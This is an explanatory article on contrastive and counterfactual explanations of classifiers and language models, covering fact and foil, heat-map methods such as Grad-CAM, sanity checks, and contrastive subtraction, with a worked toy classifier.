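# Whether counterfactual and contrastive explanations reveal why a model might have chosen another class

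## What it means to ask why a model did not choose another class

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". For a machine-learning model, it explains why the model gave one output rather than another. Researchers build such explanations for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and for language models, which answer in free text. One reason to want them is that the runner-up may help an investigator find out what in the input, if anything, was pulling the model towards a different answer.

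Suppose a classifier that assigns occupations to short biographies outputs "dentist" for a text that mentions a clinic, patients and root canals. Which of these details explain the output depends on the occupation the investigator had expected. The clinic and the patients can satisfy an investigator who had expected "accountant", but only the root canals help one who had expected "surgeon", since surgeons also have patients and work in clinics.

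In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to read 100 biographies of medical workers and mark the words that explained each person's occupation. In one setting the question was plain ("why a surgeon?"), and in the other it named an alternative ("why a surgeon rather than a physician?"). Naming the alternative roughly halved the average number of marked words, from eight to four. For one surgeon, annotators marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" only when asked the plain question.

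### Fact, foil and counterfactual

The terms "fact" and "foil" come from the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 article *Contrastive Explanation*. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not. Tim Miller adopted both terms in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his review of what philosophy and psychology offer AI researchers. For a classifier, the fact is the class the model gave, and the foil is the other class someone is asking about.

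A cause can explain the fact relative to one foil but not another. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, imagines a race at high altitude. The altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie if Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie does not. It does not explain why Johnson won rather than Williams if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Similarly, the clinic in the biography can explain why the model chose a class over one alternative but not over another.

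Philosophers disagree about what a good answer must cite. David Lewis held that it should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. When the foil is "surgeon", the root canals meet this condition but the clinic does not. Lewis explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford by citing Monash's invitation. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, Monash's invitation would still meet the condition but would no longer explain the choice. He therefore required an actual difference, meaning a cause of the fact with no counterpart on the side of the foil. By that standard, the root canals explain "dentist rather than surgeon" only if the biography contains no equally strong mention of something like an operating theatre.

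Lipton's condition works best with two real cases to compare, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill. He conceded that it is hard to apply to a thermometer whose mercury rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer and no second history in which to look for the missing counterpart. A classifier with a single biography presents the same problem, so the designer of an explanation method has to choose the counterpart. Some designers use the contribution that the same words make to the foil's score. Others create a second case by editing the biography until the output changes.

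That second approach yields a counterfactual explanation, which is a changed input that the model would have put in the foil class. The term can be confusing because a foil is also contrary to fact. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* defines a foil as an outcome that did not happen ("surgeon") and a counterfactual as a situation in which some cause is missing (the same biography without the root canals). In a later paper that borrows Lipton's title, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller criticizes most methods for answering "why not?" questions because they are counterfactual and make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. MYCIN, an early expert system, already let users ask such questions in the form "Why didn't you do X?".

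People often leave the foil unstated when they ask why something happened. When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that that was where the money was. His reply explains why he chose banks over other places, but not why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how listeners infer the missing foil. About fifty people read fifteen short scenarios and picked the foil behind a why-question, while three other groups judged what might happen next, what would be closest to the actual event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils, at 0.82, compared with 0.58 and 0.62 for the other two. Language models performed inconsistently on the same task. GPT-5.2 picked the most popular human foil in ten of the fifteen scenarios,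 Llama-3.1-70B in twelve, and two smaller models in six and five. An investigator who types "why did you say dentist?" leaves the model to infer the foil, which a few more words would specify.

Miller goes further in his review, claiming that people's explanations are always contrastive. The biography experiment by Eberle and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They found that the words people marked under the plain question and under the contrastive one agreed about as well as different annotators' words did under the same question, and concluded that people do not necessarily explain by contrast. Their annotators were rationalising labels they had been given, so the result does not bear on how people reach decisions. This dispute matters little for the study of models, since an investigator can choose the foil.

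### A toy classifier

This example uses a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs are three numbers for each biography: how often the text mentions a medical workplace, how often it uses dental terms, and a score for years of experience. The biography in question has the values (2, 1, 1). For each class, the classifier multiplies these values by fixed weights and adds the products to get the class's logit, a raw score with no natural unit.

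| Class | Weight on medical workplace | Weight on dental terms | Weight on years of experience | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.731 |
| Surgeon | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.269 |
| Accountant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0007 |

Dentist, for example, gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 8. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

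*p*(class) = *e*^(logit of that class) / sum of *e*^(logit) over all classes

The three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 2.7, which give the probabilities in the table. The classifier outputs the most probable class, which is always the one with the highest logit.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where the model's output changes from one to the other. Dentist and surgeon score equally when 3 × workplace + 2 × dental = 3 × workplace + years. The workplace term cancels, so the boundary lies where twice the dental count equals the years score. This biography is just on the dentist side, with a margin of 2 − 1 = 1. The margin over accountant is 7, and the medical workplace supplies 6 of those points, even though it adds nothing to the margin over surgeon. As with Lipton's altitude, a feature's relevance depends on the foil.

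### What "motivation for the other class" can mean

A model's "motivation" for a class it did not choose is a figure of speech. The phrase can refer to several different things, and a method that finds one of them may be useless for finding the others.

Asking why a model did not choose another class, called the foil, can mean asking what evidence the model already counted towards it. Surgeon's logit of 7 consists of 6 points from the medical workplace and 1 from years of experience. A heat map for "surgeon" shows this division of a class's score among the parts of the input, which researchers call an attribution. Subtracting one class's evidence from the other's answers a narrower question about evidence. For dentist minus surgeon, the workplace contributes 0, the dental term +2 and years of experience −1, so only years of experience favours surgeon over dentist. A related technique for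 neural networks keeps only the part of the model's internal representation that separates the two classes.

The evidence for a single class is less reliable than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If an engineer adds four times the years score to every logit, the logits become 12, 11 and 5, but the probabilities stay the same for this and every other biography. Yet years of experience now accounts for 5 of surgeon's 11 points, up from 1 of 7. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that, in neural networks generally, adding the same function to all logits can arbitrarily change a logit's sensitivity to each part of the input without changing the model's probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where altering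 the model so that its logits depend heavily on one position in a late layer radically changes a heat map but not the probabilities. Differences between logits don't have this problem, because anything added to both logits cancels.

An investigator may instead want a change that would have produced the foil. Deleting the dental term lowers dentist to 6 and leaves surgeon at 7, so the output becomes "surgeon". Raising the years score from 1 to 3 also works, because surgeon rises to 9 while dentist stays at 8. Searches for an input that flips the decision answer this kind of question, as do counterfactuals that language models write themselves, provided somebody runs the model on the edited text to check that the output changes (validity) and checks whether a smaller edit would have been enough (minimality). Neither deleting the dental term nor raising the years score shows how much evidence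 surgeon had to begin with, because most of its 7 points came from the medical workplace, which both edits leave unchanged.

The most suspicious reading of the question is that an unstated factor moved the choice. Suppose the classifier also takes 2 points off surgeon whenever a biography uses "she". A man with the values (2, 1, 3) scores 8 for dentist and 9 for surgeon, so the model labels him a surgeon. A woman with the same values scores 8 and 7, so it labels her a dentist. Someone who explains her label by pointing to the dental term is right, because without it she too would be labelled a surgeon, but the explanation omits the pronoun, which also decided the label. A factor that causally affects the output but is missing from the ordinary explanation is a hidden motivation. Heat maps can expose the pronoun only if their designers let them colour it, and searches only if their designers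 let them change it. The direct test is to swap the pronoun, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.

A model's verbal defences of another class are harder to classify. A language model that has answered "dentist" will, on request, argue for "surgeon", and its argument may include evidence, a proposed change or a factor it had not mentioned before. The model's ability to produce this argument does not guarantee that any of it played a part in the original answer. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good, from an explanation of how the decision came about. Unless there is evidence that it also explains the model's answer, a defence of the foil, here "surgeon", is only a justification of a decision the model did not make.

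### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Both terms were already in use, but many papers conflated the two qualities. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

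Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and people who do not know can only say whether it looks right. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not explain how the model reached its predictions.

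Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simplifies, so some researchers recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. That has been hard to answer because nobody can observe a large model's decision process directly, and researchers have to rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions drawn from these proxies can vary across tasks and models, and describes measuring faithfulness as still an open problem.

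The problem is worse for unchosen classes, because every class has a logit and an attribution method can divide up any of them. In the toy classifier, years of experience supplies 1 point out of 1 for "accountant". A map that coloured each feature by its share of the score would show years of experience at full strength, more vividly than anything on the map for "surgeon". But the accountant logit is just the years score, while the surgeon logit is the years score plus three times the workplace count. As long as counts cannot be negative, accountant can at best tie with surgeon, so this classifier would not label any biography "accountant" outright. The attribution for "accountant" nevertheless looks normal. An explanation for a foil is therefore no evidence that the model came close to choosing it.

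Language models give reasons for rejecting an alternative much more often when asked. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had three open models choose between candidate answers, each with a short profile. On the same 40 questions, the models gave a reason for rejecting a rival in 20.8% of cases without being asked and in 72.5% when the prompt asked for one. About 32% of the specific complaints described a fact as missing from a profile that contained it. This error rate was almost identical for volunteered and requested reasons.

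## Heat maps drawn for a class the model did not output

The toy classifier produced a normal-looking attribution for "accountant", a class it could never output outright. The same can happen with image classifiers, for which researchers developed most heat maps (also called saliency maps).

### From a logit to a picture

The simplest heat map uses the gradient of a logit. An investigator picks a class, and software works out how fast that class's logit would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass gives all of these rates: it starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For an input *x* and a class *c* with logit *S*(*c*), the map is

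*E*(*c*) = ∂*S*(*c*) / ∂*x*

In the toy classifier, the gradient is (3, 2, 0) for dentist and (3, 0, 1) for surgeon, whatever the biography contains. These are the model's weights, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about linear models in general. Several later methods multiply the gradient by the input. Here the product is each feature's contribution to the logit, (6, 2, 0) for dentist and (6, 0, 1) for surgeon. Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative values during the backward pass and tends to produce better-looking pictures.

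Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced what became one of the most widely used methods for convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the output of the last convolutional layer. This is a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs. In the VGG network they measure 14 by 14.
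2. Choose a class. Set the gradient to 1 at its logit and to 0 at every other logit, then propagate back to the feature maps.
3. Average the gradient over all positions in each feature map, which gives that map a single weight for the chosen class.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results, replace negative totals with zero and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

If *A*(*k*) is the *k*th feature map and α(*k*, *c*) its weight for class *c*, the result is

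heat map for *c* = max(0, Σ α(*k*, *c*) × *A*(*k*)), with the sum taken over all *k*

The class enters only at step 2, and it can be any class. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated this with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, which they altered imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial noise. A foil can therefore have a clear map even when the model gives it almost no probability. The backward pass starts from the foil's logit alone, so the map for "boxer" contains no comparison with the logit for "airliner".

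Step 4 also removes negative totals, which the investigator may want. Selvaraju and colleagues remove them because those regions probably belong to other classes, and because their maps located objects less well without this step. But evidence against the foil is often a good answer to "why not the foil?". In the version of the toy classifier that takes 2 points off surgeon for the word "she", a map without negative values would leave the pronoun blank. As a remedy, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient to highlight regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. They call the results counterfactual explanations, although the procedure doesn't produce a changed input or check that the output class changes.

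### The husky and the flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog beside two heat maps, one of the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin argues that a heat map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. She also objects to publishing maps only for the correct class. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the model had recognised a husky, yet the maps for all classes could be identical even if the model were always wrong. Her example is a single photograph, so it does not show how often maps for different classes look alike.

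Two classes can have similar maps because they share most of their evidence, as dentist and surgeon share the medical workplace. An investigator who looked only at the brightest feature would find the same one in both maps. Dental terms and years of experience, which decide between the two classes, would look faint. This is not an error in the method, because the toy classifier counts the workplace towards both classes.

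That explanation fits two breeds of dog better than it fits a dog and a flute. But Grad-CAM can also produce similar pictures because every class's map is a weighted sum of the same feature maps. Suppose a network has two feature maps that are active mainly on the dog. The first has a value of 10 on the dog and 1 on the background, and the second has 8 and 0. If their weights for "husky" are 0.5 and 0.4, the husky map has a value of 8.2 on the dog and 0.5 on the background. If their weights for "flute" are only 0.05 and 0.02, the flute map has values of 0.66 and 0.05. Software usually scales each map to its own maximum before colouring it, which puts the background at 6% of full strength for husky and 8% for flute. The two pictures then look almost the same, although the flute map's value on the dog is about a twelfth of the husky map's.

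The unscaled heat map values can therefore be worth keeping. Selvaraju and colleagues used them to test maps drawn for a network's five most probable classes. A map counted as a hit if it peaked on the right object or, when the class was absent from the image, if its peak stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for an earlier method.

Heat maps sometimes differ by class. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model that answers questions about images what colour a fire hydrant was, and used Grad-CAM to draw a map for each of three answers. The map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. They also showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers chose correctly 61.23% of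 the time with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so the better method gave only a modest advantage. These images were also a favourable case, because two objects usually occupy different places, whereas a husky and the breed the model ranked second occupy the same pixels.

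### Scrambling the model

Until 2018, researchers judged heat maps largely by how they looked. Adebayo and colleagues then proposed two checks of whether the maps depended on the model at all.

In the first check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer that produces the logits and working down, and redrew the map at each stage. They also randomised each layer on its own. In the other check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran the checks on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for handwritten digits and items of clothing.

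Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Results were mixed for methods that multiply the gradient by the input, including integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, distinguishing positive from negative values, dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, which a person looking at the bird would have missed.

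Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. They traced the likely cause in a network with a single convolutional layer, where a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. Within a uniform patch, the same units are active everywhere, but the pattern changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the weights are random.

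These checks are relevant to foils because randomising the logit layer scrambles the links between classes and features, much as choosing a different class would. A map that stays much the same after randomisation probably won't distinguish the foil from the fact. Guided backpropagation fits this reasoning, since Selvaraju and colleagues had already found that its maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" were very similar.

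Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the task. If the task is to classify handwritten digits, a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on.

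Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right map would not match the whole visible object. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Another paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation now performed as well as plain gradients. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the checks gave no reason to prefer one method over the other, and that carefully performed checks might be too weak to distinguish between many methods.

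Their evidence is mainly example images, and they tested only those two methods. Still, this evidence undermines a blanket verdict against guided backpropagation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise concludes that a failed check shows only that some combinations of method, network and task yield plausible maps regardless of the model's weights, not that the method ignores the weights in general. The espresso experiment does not settle the question of foils, however, because "baboon" was not among the labels the network could give, so nobody could ask for its map.

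### Changing the class instead

A method can pass the 2018 checks even if its maps do not change with the class, because the checks alter only the network. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether maps change with the class. For each image, they drew a map for each of the model's two most probable classes and measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed on a given network if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, which is a lenient standard.

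They tested their own method, CASE, and five methods from the Grad-CAM family on four convolutional networks. CASE removes from a class's gradient what it has in common with classes the model often confuses with that class. The table gives their results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows a repeat of the test on DenseNet, with the maps drawn from its final normalisation layer rather than its final convolutional layer.

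| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet | DenseNet, normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM, which had passed in 2018, failed on three of the four networks. Its *p*-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt may simply mean that the data were inconclusive. On ResNet and VGG, its *p*-value rounds to 1, which in a one-sided test of this kind indicates that the overlap was typically above half.

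The DenseNet results are the most informative because the network and its predictions were the same in both columns, and only the layer from which each method drew its maps differed. With that change, four of the six methods went from passing to failing. Williamson and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer than 20 of the convolutional layer's channels are active for an average class, whereas nearly all of the normalisation layer's channels are. An investigator who had used only the later layer might have concluded that DenseNet relied on the same region for both classes, although the similarity between the maps would have been at least partly an artefact of the choice of layer.

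The overlap test can penalize heat maps that are correct. A model's second choice is often similar to its first, such as another breed of dog, and the two may legitimately depend on the same pixels. A method that forces the maps to differ would pass the test without being more faithful. Williamson and colleagues also kept only images that the model had classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that most often prompt questions about another class.

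A common test of faithfulness would not have revealed the problem. Williamson and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. On ResNet, the average drop was 0.136 for Grad-CAM and 0.141 for CASE, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though only CASE had passed the overlap test. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing metrics because most of them measure only how the highlighted pixels affect a single class.

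There is less direct evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. Attention rollout, a popular method for these networks, combines the attention weights of successive layers. The standard calculation doesn't use the logits, so it produces the same map for "husky" and "flute". *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, several of them transformers, and found that rollout gave consistently stable maps but located objects poorly. Grad-CAM and related methods were less robust on transformers in which every patch can attend to every other. The benchmark measured faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and the computation required, but not sensitivity to class, and a map that doesn't depend on the class can still score well on robustness.

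Elisha and colleagues came closer by scoring how well maps separate a class from a similar one. On both of their vision transformers, a version of Grad-CAM scored worst of five methods, below even rollout. But they had adapted some of the methods to answer contrastive questions, so the scores do not measure how much an ordinary map changes when the investigator picks another class. They also found that maps explained broad groups such as "car" better than single classes within a group. They think this is probably because classes within a group share many features.

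Two similar maps therefore don't show whether the model uses the same region for both classes or the method would have highlighted that region for any class. A simple test is to mask the region, run the model again and read both logits. If each logit in the husky example were the sum of the values on its map, masking the dog would lower the "husky" logit about twelve times as much as the "flute" logit, a difference the similar maps don't show. Heat maps are a poor substitute for this test. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the effects of masking patches of 2,510 images, the rank correlation was only 0.254, and the three earlier methods they tried had lower correlations.

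Masking may also confirm that the region matters to both classes. In the toy classifier, masking the medical workplace would lower both logits by 6 points and leave the margin between them unchanged.

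## Subtracting one class's evidence from another's

Subtracting surgeon's contributions from dentist's, feature by feature, removes the medical workplace from the explanation. Subtracting accountant's leaves it as the largest entry.

| Evidence | Medical workplace | Dental terms | Years of experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For dentist alone | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Dentist minus surgeon | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
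| Dentist minus accountant | 6 | 2 | −1 | 7 |

In the last two rows, the total is the margin over the foil. Positive entries favour the fact and negative ones favour the foil.

Subtracting heat maps this way requires their unscaled values. In the husky-and-flute example, subtracting the unscaled flute map from the husky map leaves 7.54 on the dog and 0.45 on the background. But if software first scales each map to its own maximum, the difference is exactly zero on the dog and about −0.015 on the background. Stretched to full colour, this artefact of scaling would look like strong evidence for "flute" in the background.

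### Many foils at once

A classifier for 200 bird species has 199 possible foils for every answer. An investigator can subtract the average of all their maps, but most of those species were never in contention. Subtracting only the runner-up's map ignores the species in third place. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed a compromise that weights each foil by how strongly the model favours it. If φ(*t*) is the attribution for class *t*, then

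weighted contrast for *t* = φ(*t*) − Σ α(*s*) × φ(*s*), with the sum taken over every other class *s*

α(*s*) = *e*^(logit of *s*) / sum of *e*^(logit) over all classes except *t*

The weights α add up to 1. For the dentist's biography, surgeon gets a weight of 0.9975 and accountant 0.0025, which gives a weighted contrast of (0.015, 2, −1), almost the same as subtracting surgeon alone. A plain average of the two foils would have given the workplace 3 points.

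The weighted contrast turns out to be what a heat map shows if the backward pass starts at a class's probability instead of its logit. Under softmax, raising a class's own logit slightly raises its probability *p*(*t*) at the rate *p*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)). Raising another class's logit lowers it at the rate *p*(*t*)*p*(*s*). The chain rule then gives

∂*p*(*t*)/∂*x* = *p*(*t*)(1 − *p*(*t*)) × [∂*S*(*t*)/∂*x* − Σ (*p*(*s*) / (1 − *p*(*t*))) × ∂*S*(*s*)/∂*x*]

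The fraction inside the sum is the probability of *s* divided by the total probability of all classes other than *t*, which equals α(*s*). The expression in square brackets is therefore the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it cancels when software scales the map. The result also holds for Grad-CAM, provided the investigator skips the step that replaces negative totals with zero.

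In practice, that factor can still be small enough to cause trouble. It is about 10⁻²⁰ for the "boxer" that Grad-CAM found in a picture the network called an airliner. Taking the gradient of the log probability instead avoids the problem because the factor becomes 1 − *p*(*t*). The usual training loss is minus the log probability, so its gradient is also proportional to the weighted contrast. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had already built contrastive maps by combining Grad-CAM's weighting with the gradients of a loss.

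### Blurring birds

Wang and Wang give an example in which a network labelled a seabird "northern fulmar" with a probability of 0.731 and put "black-footed albatross" second at 0.221. The ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both species highlighted the bird. Blurring the regions that the albatross map marked as negative should have raised the probability of albatross, but the probability fell to 0.013. With the weighted contrast, the same procedure raised it to 0.835.

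Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They kept only images on which the runner-up class had a probability above 0.1, and blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map. They then measured the runner-up's relative probability, which is its share of the top two classes' combined probability.

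| What remained unblurred | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Regions marked as favouring the runner-up | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Regions marked as counting against it | 0.402 | 0.199 |

With the ordinary map, the runner-up gained even when only the regions supposedly against it remained. A likely reason is that blurring destroys detail the network needs to tell similar birds apart, which pushes both classes towards 0.5. The same effect could largely explain the rise to 0.461, but not the rise to 0.759, which is well above 0.5 and means that the runner-up typically overtook the winner.

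Eriksson and colleagues consider these results unsurprising, because the test measures class probabilities and the contrastive map comes from the gradient of a class probability. They found the same pattern in another experiment, on nine networks, where they changed each pixel slightly in the direction a gradient indicated. Following the ordinary gradient raised the logit, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. Each method did well on the quantity it differentiates, so neither result shows that one is the better explanation in general.

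The blurring test is partly circular, but the contrastive map could still have failed it, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and blurring much of a photograph is a large one. Its success is evidence that the regions it marks can change the decision. Eriksson and colleagues obtained numbers close to the original ones, but their heat maps had much larger negative areas. They attribute the difference to drawing choices that Wang and Wang did not describe.

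The contrastive map's advantage mostly disappears when one class dominates. On images where the runner-up's probability was below 0.1, keeping the regions that favoured the top class gave that class a relative probability of 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. The weights α still add up to 1 in such cases, but they can be spread over many unlikely classes whose evidence partly cancels out. To find out why a confident model missed the correct class, an investigator should therefore subtract only that class's evidence.

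The usefulness of a contrastive map also depends on the method used to make the original map. When Eriksson and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, most maps seemed unrelated to the image, with or without the contrast. They had more success with a version of attention rollout that weights attention by the gradient, which makes the map depend on the class. Standard rollout gives the same map for every class. On one photograph of food, the gradient-weighted version highlighted rice for one class and noodles for another.

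### What the two classes share

Subtraction discards whatever supports both classes, and sometimes that is what an investigator wants to see. A doctor reviewing an uncertain diagnosis may want to know which part of a scan fits two diseases. Wang and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Deliberative Explanations*, find such regions by multiplying attributions instead of subtracting them:

1. Draw an attribution map for each class, and another for a score that estimates how difficult the image is to classify.
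2. At each location, list the classes with the largest attributions. Wang and Vasconcelos used three, taken from the network's top five predictions.
3. For each pair of classes that appears in a list, multiply the two class maps and the difficulty map together.
4. Keep the locations where the product exceeds a threshold, and report them with the names of the two classes.

Multiplying the toy classifier's contributions to dentist and surgeon gives (36, 0, 0), so only the workplace remains. Wang and Vasconcelos use attributions to probabilities, so a region can favour both classes only at the expense of others. Neither class has to be the model's answer. For example, in a photograph that a network labelled "pelagic cormorant", one region was ambiguous between two species of raven, which share black legs and a fan-shaped black tail.

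They tested the method on the 100 most difficult images in each of two collections. For birds, they counted a region as truly ambiguous if annotators described that body part similarly for both species. Random regions had a precision of about 20%, and every version of the method did substantially better. In a separate test, online workers saw a region and tried to pick the two species from five. The workers agreed with the method on 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% of random crops.

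Both tests compare the method's output with what people think looks alike, so they measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. A network might confuse two gulls because of the water behind them, and a map that correctly showed this would score badly.

Wang and Vasconcelos later worked on the opposite problem in *SCOUT* (2020), whose maps highlight regions that are informative about the predicted class but not about a chosen alternative. Reversing the two classes gives a companion map for the alternative. *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023) combines both kinds of explanation.

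### The direction that separates two classes

The same subtraction can take place inside the network. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply it to text classifiers, at the last step before the logits. By then the network has turned the text into a list of numbers, the vector *h*. The final layer multiplies *h* by a weight vector *w* for each class, so the margin between fact and foil is

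*w*(fact) · *h* − *w*(foil) · *h* = *u* · *h*, where *u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil)

Any part of *h* at right angles to *u* adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi and colleagues remove it by projecting *h* onto *u*:

contrastive representation = ((*u* · *h*) / (*u* · *u*)) × *u*

In the toy classifier, *h* is simply the input (2, 1, 1). With surgeon as the foil, *u* is (3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 1) = (0, 2, −1). Then *u* · *h* = 1 and *u* · *u* = 5, so the projection is (0, 0.4, −0.2), which contains no trace of the workplace. The classifier scores this new input 0.8 for dentist and −0.2 for surgeon. The margin is still 1, although the logits themselves have changed from 8 and 7. (A footnote in the paper mistakenly has both logits unchanged.)

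To find out whether a factor matters, Jacovi and colleagues remove it and measure the change in the fact's relative probability:

effect = [*p*(fact) / (*p*(fact) + *p*(foil))] before − [the same ratio] after

This ratio depends only on the margin, which the projection preserves, so the projection cannot change the measured effect. The reported effects are contrastive because the formula includes a foil.

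They first tested the method on a factor they had planted. The task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one version of the data, entailed hypotheses began with "Indeed" and all others with "Though". This first word separates entailment from the other two classes but doesn't help tell contradiction from neutral, so a good contrastive method should rank it first only when entailment is the fact or the foil. The method ranked the word correctly in 98.45% of cases, and in 96.9% and 96.1% when they planted words for contradiction and neutral. This is strong evidence that the method can find a single decisive word, although natural cues rarely separate classes so clearly.

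Classifiers trained on real data often tend to predict entailment when every content word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Jacovi and colleagues then studied this cue by removing the directions in *h* from which a linear classifier could detect the overlap. For predictions of entailment, the average effect was 0.433 with neutral as the foil and 0.006 with contradiction as the foil. Word overlap therefore seems to help the model choose entailment over neutral, but not over contradiction.

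The toy classifier shows why the second half of that conclusion needs care. Deleting the dental term lowers dentist's margin by 2 points whichever class is the foil. But the effect is 0.462 against surgeon and 0.006 against accountant, because accountant starts 7 points behind and is still 5 points behind after the deletion. An effect near zero can therefore mean either that a factor is irrelevant to the foil or that the foil was too far behind for the factor to matter. Measuring the change in margin would distinguish the two cases.

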